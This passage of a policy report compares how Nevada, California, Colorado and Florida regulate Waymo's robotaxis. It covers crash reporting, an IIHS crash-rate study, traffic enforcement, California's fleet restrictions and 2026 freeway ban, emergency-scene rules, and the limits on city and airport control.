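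The Authority uses the summaries only to judge whether the $1.5 million insurance minimum is high enough, and it reports its conclusion to legislators every December, with the companies' figures combined. Sums paid in the first year are a poor guide to whether the minimum is adequate, because serious injury claims often take more than a year to settle. The first report that can include Waymo's figures is due in December 2027, months after that year's regular legislative session, and the next regular session is in 2029.

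Both summaries also leave out crashes between rides, such as when a robotaxi hits a cyclist while driving empty and waiting for a request.

The annual business report is due by 15 May and doesn't cover crashes. The Nevada Administrative Code (2018) requires the company to describe its services and any new products, give the number of trips it arranged, and state its revenue band. Only Authority employees may see the report, which would show how many rides Waymo gave in Las Vegas but not how many miles its cars drove.

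The company must keep records of its trips, vehicle inspections, complaints and crashes for at least three years. Under this section, the Authority may inspect them only as needed to investigate a complaint, such as one from a passenger, and the company can withhold anything proprietary. Any records the Authority obtains stay confidential.

### California: crashes, stuck cars and trips

California began collecting crash reports from companies testing driverless cars in 2014, seven years before NHTSA did. Under the older rules, these companies had to send the DMV Form OL316 within ten days of any crash that caused death, injury or any property damage. The DMV posts the forms online, and Teoh and colleagues note that many describe extremely minor incidents.

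The 2018 rules applied this duty to testing and appear not to have extended it to cars running under a deployment permit. If so, the DMV was entitled to less information about a company's crashes once the company had a commercial fleet.

The 2026 rules broaden the focus from crashes to other signs of trouble. Companies used to submit a yearly count of *disengagements*, times when the system or its test driver ended automated driving. The count was a weak measure because a company could lower it by testing on easy roads. In drafting the new rules, the DMV proposed replacing it with data on system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. New applicants must provide some of this data, and companies that already hold deployment permits, such as Waymo, very probably must supply similar data as they operate.

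The CPUC collects data on the taxi service itself. Its 2020 decision requires quarterly reports that include where each trip begins and ends, how far the cars drive with and without passengers, and how many people ask for a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. The CPUC publishes these reports without the parts it accepts as confidential.

Those omissions have been in dispute since San Francisco's protest in 2023. California gathers far more data than the other three states, but some of the data most useful to cities and bus operators may not reach them.

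### Colorado and Florida: ordinary crash law

The only regular report that Colorado's 2017 act requires is CDOT's yearly report to legislators on testing. It could omit most of what Waymo does in Denver unless the company volunteers the information. If Waymo has a carrier permit, the permit might add some reporting duties.

Colorado's ordinary traffic law requires the driver in an injury crash to notify the police immediately, which is hard to apply to an empty car. A State Patrol spokesperson told The Colorado Sun that the law doesn't treat operating companies as drivers. The spokesperson was talking about tickets, but if the same reading applies to crash reports, nobody on the robotaxi's side would have a legal duty to call.

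The gap may have little effect, since the other driver still has to call the police. Denver7, a local television station, reported that Waymo's cars can detect a collision and alert the company's support staff. Denver police advise passengers and bystanders to call them and wait at the scene.

Florida's crash law also requires the driver to notify the police, but in 2019 the legislature allowed a driverless car's owner, or someone acting for the owner, to do so instead. A car that can alert the police by itself also meets the requirement.

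The main sections of Florida law on driverless cars and rideshare companies don't require a separate crash report to the Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles, or any annual report of miles and crashes. The company has to keep ride records, but these are of little use to a regulator who doesn't know there is something to look for.

### One crash in four states

Suppose a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi on Wednesday 10 March 2027. The robotaxi is driving itself, and its paying rider ends up with a sore neck. The damage comes to $3,000. No airbag goes off, both cars can drive away, and the police come and write a report.

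If the rider goes to hospital for treatment, the company must report the crash to NHTSA by Monday 15 March. If the rider goes home, the company must still report it by 15 April because the damage exceeds $1,000. These deadlines are the same in all four states. Within a month or two, anyone could find the crash in NHTSA's file. The entry would give the city and month, but the narrative might not be readable.

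The table shows what each state adds, assuming that the company is Waymo and that the car is in ordinary commercial service.

| State | Reports to state agencies | What the public can see beyond the federal file |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | The Transportation Authority gets the crash as part of a total, in the summaries due in spring and autumn 2027 | At most, combined figures for several companies in the Authority's report to legislators |
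| California | The DMV gets an ordinary accident report within 10 days, and probably further data under the 2026 rules; the CPUC gets the trip in quarterly data | Trip data, with confidential parts removed |
| Colorado | None under the 2017 act | Nothing specific to robotaxis |
| Florida | None under the driverless-car or rideshare laws | Nothing specific to robotaxis |

In Nevada, Waymo's first summary would probably count the crash but show no payment for it, because the claim would be only a few weeks old. The payment might never appear, since the other driver's insurer would normally pay and Waymo might not learn how much.

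The police report is another possible source, but states limit who can get one. Florida, for example, withholds crash reports from most people for 60 days. A Tampa resident who wanted to know about the crash would do best to check the federal file.

### The Denver crash of 27 August 2026

A real crash much like this one happened in Denver five days before Waymo opened to the public there. At about 2:30 pm on 27 August, an empty Waymo had stopped on West 8th Avenue at Delaware Street, with a car stopped behind it. A third vehicle hit that car and pushed it into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously hurt, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026).

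The two human drivers blamed the Waymo, saying it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross. One of the drivers hadn't seen a pedestrian. The junction has no marked crosswalk, but Colorado law requires cars to yield to pedestrians at unmarked ones too. The police cited the driver at the back for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash.

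That finding is convincing, because a driver should leave enough room to stop, but it doesn't settle whether there was a good reason for the Waymo to stop. The car's cameras very probably recorded whether a pedestrian was there, but Colorado's 2017 act doesn't require Waymo to give the recording to a state agency or publish it.

Waymo's federal duty to report the crash depended on details that Westword didn't give. If anyone went to hospital, an airbag deployed or any of the three vehicles needed towing, Waymo had to report by 1 September, the day the public service opened. If none of that happened but the damage exceeded $1,000, it had until 15 September. With less damage than that, it didn't have to report the crash, because its car had been struck from behind.

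Denver's police called the August crash the first reported collision involving a Waymo in the city, but the federal file lists the two earlier ones, from January and June. Neither injured anyone, and perhaps nobody reported them to the police. In both, the car was in manual mode at impact, so the August crash may still have been the first in Denver with a Waymo driving itself.

### What the crash data can support

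The most careful recent use of the federal file is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The comparison is difficult because Waymo had to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention. The researchers took all companies' federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents with a human driving, and events that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They then read each narrative to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They decided yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups.

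Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate and compare it with police records and federal estimates of human driving. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion |
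| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from about 60% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix, where humans crash more often than in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a similar reduction of 67%.

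The judgement about which crashes were reported to police matters much more. Counting only the crashes definitely reported to police would give Waymo 25, a rate 88% below the human one. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but this would compare all Waymo crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. Anyone who divides the raw federal count by Waymo's mileage and compares the result with the human rate makes the same mistake.

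The study's approach is sensible, and other studies using different methods have also found lower crash rates for Waymo. But it is subjective and depends on narratives that Waymo wrote and partly redacted. Some of the detailed findings are also uncertain. Waymo's rate of rear-ending another vehicle was 91% lower, but this figure is based on two crashes. Its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower, but the margin of error includes no difference.

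The injury figures also require caution, because nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to get hurt. The study found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence about deaths because human drivers would average only about one in 50 million miles. Westword counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by August 2026, none considered the Waymo's fault.

Two-thirds of the 159 crashes happened in driverless operation, and the automated car was the striking vehicle in 14% of them. The Colorado Sun mistakenly gave two-thirds as the share of crashes in which the driverless car was neither the striking vehicle nor the main contributor.

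The study supports a fairly strong conclusion about Waymo on city streets in its older markets. IIHS president David Harkey made a similarly limited claim in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), saying the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study covers less than a fifth of the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo says it had driven by June 2026. The study's four cities include none of the four where Waymo went driverless that summer, and it includes no freeway driving.

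Useful crash figures for a new city will take time to accumulate. If 50 cars in Denver each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.8 million miles in a year. At Waymo's past rate, they would have two or three crashes worth reporting to the police, compared with about seven for human drivers. A few extra crashes in one month could erase most of that difference.

Colorado and Florida could not do even this calculation from the reports their laws require, because those reports don't include mileage. No one could repeat the study for a company that keeps its mileage private. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving reported separately. They also propose a standard damage scale, one clearly marked main record per crash, and a ban on redacting entire narratives. The 2025 amendment removed many trivial crashes from the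 file but did not add a mileage requirement.

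## Tickets, suspensions and the powers of cities

When a driverless taxi makes an illegal U-turn in San Diego, the police can send its operator a notice that carries no fine. In Denver, the police can't cite anyone, according to the Colorado State Patrol. For a company of Waymo's size, a single ticket matters much less than a state's power to restrict its whole fleet, which only California clearly has among the four states. California's DMV used it in November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. None of the four states lets a city decide whether robotaxis may use its streets.

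### Who gets the ticket

In August 2026, Colorado officials gave The Colorado Sun seemingly conflicting answers about whether police can ticket a Waymo. Sherri Mendez of the State Patrol said officers could pull one over but could not ticket it, because state law "doesn't include operating companies as 'drivers'". Brent Weisberg, a spokesman for Denver's Department of Public Safety, said the city's police handle moving violations, though he could find none issued to Waymo. Denver's transport department said the cars can get parking tickets because they must follow the same kerbside rules as every other vehicle.

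These answers are compatible, because Weisberg was explaining which police force handles moving violations in Denver, and that doesn't establish that a ticket would stand. A robotaxi that runs a red light breaks Colorado law, but the 2017 act doesn't name anyone as responsible. Colorado's traffic code defines a driver as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle, and no human fits that description when a Waymo is driving itself.

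A prosecutor could argue that Waymo does. Colorado law generally counts a corporation as a person, and the act permits a "person" to use a driving system, which describes Waymo. But courts usually read penal laws narrowly, and no Colorado court appears to have ruled on the question. For now the State Patrol's reading is the safer one, and it also applies to Denver's police, because the city can't hold driving systems to a different standard. Parking tickets avoid the problem because they attach to the vehicle, regardless of who or what parked it.

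Nevada's statute treats the driving system as performing a driver's physical acts but doesn't specify who pays the ticket when the system breaks a traffic law. The DMV's 2012 rule probably settles this, since it makes whoever engages the system the car's operator, even if they do so remotely. A ticket might then go to Waymo or to an employee who sent the car out. It could not go to an ordinary rider, because the legislature decided in 2017 that starting a trip doesn't make a passenger the driver.

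In Florida the driving system is itself the operator, so a ticket issued to the operator would, read literally, go to software. The section that makes the system the operator has no provision making the car's owner responsible for fines instead. When Florida's legislators wanted the owner to stand in for a missing driver, they said so explicitly, as they did in 2019 for reporting crashes to the police.

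Arizona and Texas changed their laws to let police cite robotaxis, according to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. Colorado's legislators are considering how to do so in 2027.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets police report a driverless car's traffic violations to the company and the DMV through a notice instead of a ticket. An earlier draft would have made manufacturers liable in traffic court for any violation their cars committed, but the final act gave the courts no role. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state courts, had opposed the draft in a letter, *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), calling the traffic court procedure "not operationally viable".

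The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the part of its 2026 rules that covers commercial fleets, sets out the procedure, which began on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a violation of state traffic law or a local traffic ordinance fills in a notice with the time, place, number plate and alleged offence, and must confirm that the driving system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.

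The company has 72 hours from receiving a notice to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's behaviour put someone in danger. An industry memo, the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), explains that an officer may also tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.

These notices carry no fine, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* called them tickets. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest what happened. In a statement quoted by Jalopnik, the Teamsters union complained of "unequal enforcement", since a human driver would face a citation or even a criminal charge for the same thing.

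The union is right about a single violation. But a long run of them could have far worse consequences for the company than for a human driver, who can lose only one licence. The DMV can demand video and sensor data about each notice and suspend a company that doesn't answer, so the company can lose permission to run its whole fleet. The rules don't specify how many notices should lead to action, however, so the deterrent depends on how the DMV responds to them.

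### From Cruise to the 2026 rules

The DMV first stopped a large robotaxi fleet in 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

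On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors ended its funding of Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The older rules gave the California DMV few options short of suspending a company's permit. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The 2026 rules let the DMV order such a cut. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, bar them from particular roads or districts, prohibit them from driving in certain weather, shorten their hours, or require a human in each car.

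The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before restricting or suspending a permit. It can act immediately on several grounds, including an imminent hazard, a misrepresentation about safety, or an open federal recall of the driving system. In the case of a recall, the DMV may suspend only the recalled cars. Waymo recalled its fleet twice in the spring and summer of 2026, so this power could be broad.

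A company under an immediate order has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction.

The rules also give the DMV more information to base its decisions on. A company with a deployment permit must send the DMV its federal crash reports in full, which the public often sees only in redacted form. Every quarter, the company must also report its mileage and each case of a car getting stuck. Failing to answer the DMV's questions on time is now a ground for suspension too. Cruise's dispute over the video suggests why the DMV wanted a firmer right to information.

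### The freeway ban of November 2026

The DMV announced on 17 November that it had barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways as of 11 November. It acted after two incidents in the Bay Area, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three Waymos had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

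Construction zones had already prompted Waymo's June recall. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into them despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. In imposing the ban, it applied the new legal test, an imminent hazard, and used one of the listed remedies, closing a type of road. Waymo said nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and its cars had hit nothing. That is a fair point about the outcome, but road workers have little protection from a car that drives into a closed lane.

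Waymo may return once it shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists aboard. There is no sign that it asked for a hearing or that the DMV had lifted the ban by early December.

The ban made little immediate difference in San Diego, where Waymo had launched without freeway driving. It had more effect outside California, because Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, including Miami. A Californian order had also preceded Cruise's nationwide pause. In Florida, Waymo chose to pause and could resume whenever it wanted.

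### What the other three states could do

The table compares the main powers over a fleet that each state's driverless-vehicle laws provide.

| State | Agency | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | DMV | Suspend, revoke or restrict the deployment permit | Must have one of the grounds in its rules |
| Nevada | Transportation Authority | Suspend or revoke the fare permit; fine up to $100,000 per violation | Only wilful violations that endanger the public in a way unrelated to chapter 482A |
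| Nevada | DMV | Fine up to $2,500 | Only violations of chapter 482A or its rules |
| Colorado | State Patrol | Impound a car | Only unapproved testing of a system that can't obey the law |
| Florida | Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles | No power to suspend a driverless fleet | No operating permit to withdraw |

Nevada's largest penalties, suspension and a $100,000 fine, are hard to use against bad driving. Section 706B.280 of the Nevada Revised Statutes rules out both for matters related to chapter 482A, which covers testing and operating autonomous vehicles, and bad driving is almost certainly related to that chapter. A software fault is also hard to describe as wilful. The Transportation Authority could more plausibly act against a company that knowingly ignored reports of passengers assaulting each other, if that also broke its permit or the rules on fare services.

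A company may not send a passenger a car that fails to comply with chapter 482A, but the Authority apparently can't punish a company that does, because the violation is related to chapter 482A. The same objection could defeat the boundary condition in Waymo's August order. Read literally, section 706B.280 also has no penalty for ordinary breaches, such as filing a crash summary late.

The Nevada DMV can impose fines of up to $2,500 for violations of chapter 482A. That is a small amount for Waymo, equal to the revenue from about 127 rides at the average 2026 fare of $19.69 calculated by the price-comparison service RideWise. The chapter doesn't expressly let the DMV suspend a fleet. Knowingly falsifying a document submitted to the DMV under the chapter is a gross misdemeanour, which matters more in a system that relies on self-certification.

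It is therefore unclear whether either agency could act if three Waymos drove into a construction closure on I-15 in Las Vegas. The only performance requirement that clearly applies to the cars is reaching a minimal risk condition, and they would not necessarily have failed to do that. Nevada would have to rely on Waymo or NHTSA.

In Colorado, the State Patrol's power to impound doesn't extend to a commercial service. If Waymo has a carrier permit from the Public Utilities Commission, the commission could presumably suspend the permit for something like lapsed insurance, but probably not for poor driving, because the state bans special standards for driving systems.

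Florida's best tool may be vehicle registration, because section 319.145 sets conditions for driverless cars registered there. But the statute has no procedure for deciding that a whole fleet no longer meets them. Either state could ask a court to stop a dangerous service, but that would be slower and less certain to succeed than a regulator's order.

### Fire engines and ambulances

On 8 July, the day Waymo announced its four new cities, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Administrator Jonathan Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes were not edge cases.

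The letter noted that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews risk fines and even jail. It didn't order a recall or set a deadline for fixing the cars. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* gave the end of July as the deadline, but the letter used that date for scheduling meetings where companies would present solutions. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, said the agency had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles. These could eventually give it a more specific rule to enforce.

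The letter named no company, though The Next Web thought the details pointed to Waymo, which has the largest fleet. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a reply. Earlier in 2026, when emergency crews in several cities complained, Waymo said it valued their feedback and had trained more than 35,000 responders, according to a summary by AI Directory.

In the same summary, an Austin police leader said Waymos often failed to respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what the company had told them. City officials said a driverless car had blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, and that reaching Waymo's remote staff had sometimes taken more than two minutes.

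California's rules address these delays. Assembly Bill 1777 also amended section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, as AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, an unofficial copy of the act, shows. Under the DMV's matching rules, a company running driverless cars must certify from 1 July 2026 that:

- it has an emergency phone line that staff who know the car's situation will answer within 30 seconds
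- someone standing near the car can reach those staff just as quickly through a voice link on the vehicle
- the staff can immobilise the car, move it as an emergency official directs, or let the official move it
- it will tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an official's *emergency geofencing message*

The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and a car stuck in traffic could take much longer to leave. The rule would still have been useful during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when an official could have told Waymo to keep more cars from entering the worst areas. It would have done less for cars that had already stopped and were waiting for remote help.

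The other states require less. Nevada's Transportation Authority required a 24-hour contact as a condition of its August approvals. Two weeks before the public launch in Denver, the fire department's training with Waymo on how to keep the cars from impeding emergency crews was still "upcoming". Colorado's 2017 act doesn't require such training, and no specific state rule required Waymo's work with Tampa's emergency services.

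### What cities may not do

Nevada's ban on local regulation is the most explicit. Section 482A.110 makes the DMV the only body that may regulate the technology and voids any local ordinance on it. For companies with a fare permit, section 706B.290 also bars local taxes and fees, local operating permits, and any requirement that doesn't apply to everyone who drives a motor vehicle. Las Vegas or Clark County could lower a speed limit for all traffic but not for robotaxis alone. They may still require a business licence on the same terms as for other businesses.

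Florida bars local governments from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on autonomous vehicles. Colorado's ban on special standards for driving systems is worded more narrowly. Denver can still close a street to all cars or ticket a badly parked Waymo.

California's cities get notice of the roads the cars will use, but they can't refuse permission. They have some influence over emergencies through geofencing messages and, from 2028, local penalties.

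### What airports still may

Airports keep more control than cities because they manage their own terminals, roads and pick-up areas.

Nevada law lets an airport require a permit, charge a fee and set other conditions for robotaxis. Clark County owns Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, so it can refuse Waymo access to the terminal, though it can't bar Waymo from the Strip. The law is untidily drafted. The airport exception applies only to section 706B.290, but section 482A.110 separately bars local governments from imposing "any other requirement" on autonomous vehicles. A court would probably follow the specific provision on airports, since the same 2017 bill created both sections. Neither Waymo nor the airport appears to have announced a permit.

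**Denver.** The airport requires the same permit and registration from Waymo as from Uber and Lyft, which fits Colorado's rule against special standards for driving systems. Waymo vice president Suzanne Philion told The Colorado Sun (2025) in September 2025 that talks were under way, and they were still continuing almost a year later.

**Tampa.** Florida's exception for airports is smaller. An airport may charge robotaxis reasonable fees, in line with what similar services pay, and choose where they wait and pick up passengers. The exception doesn't mention permits, so Tampa's airport would have a weaker case than Harry Reid for keeping Waymo out.

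**San Diego.** The regional airport authority decides, now that the CPUC has dropped its own approval step for airport service.

San Francisco has used this power at its airport. Its 2025 permit for Waymo began with testing, first with human drivers and then without, before any public rides. In 2023 the city had asked the CPUC for gradual expansion on its streets and failed to get it, but it could set its own conditions at the airport because it owns the airport.

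### One rule for the state, or one for each city

Companies and state regulators argue that a robotaxi service crosses city boundaries many times a day and can't work under different rules in each city. Judging a driving system also takes expertise that most cities lack, and even Nevada's DMV lacked it in 2012. Councils could also use safety rules to protect local taxis. Much of the San Diego opposition was openly about drivers' jobs, which is a legitimate political concern but not evidence that the cars are dangerous.

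Cities reply that they deal with the consequences. Their buses wait behind stalled cars, and their fire crews have to get around them. In January 2026, San Diego's transit board said communities should be able to vote on whether to allow driverless cars (Times of San Diego, 2026). *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*, by the head of Los Angeles's transport department, similarly recommended that the city council support bills giving priority to local control (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025).

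On 14 September, two weeks after Waymo opened in San Diego, the city council also unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution has no legal effect on Waymo. Local transport officials renewed the call in November after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

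The freeway ban supports the state's side as much as the cities'. It suggests that Waymo's problems were real, but also that a state regulator with the right powers can deal with them across California at once, which no city could have done. The case for a single statewide rule is weaker in Colorado and Florida, where the state stops cities from regulating robotaxis but gives no agency a clear power to restrict a fleet that drives badly.

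California's emergency geofencing is a more proportionate remedy for blocked fire engines and trolleys than a local veto, because it lets local officials clear an area when they need to without giving them control of the whole service. Colorado, Florida and Nevada could adopt something similar while keeping a single statewide rule on how the cars must drive. In Nevada, that would probably require legislation.
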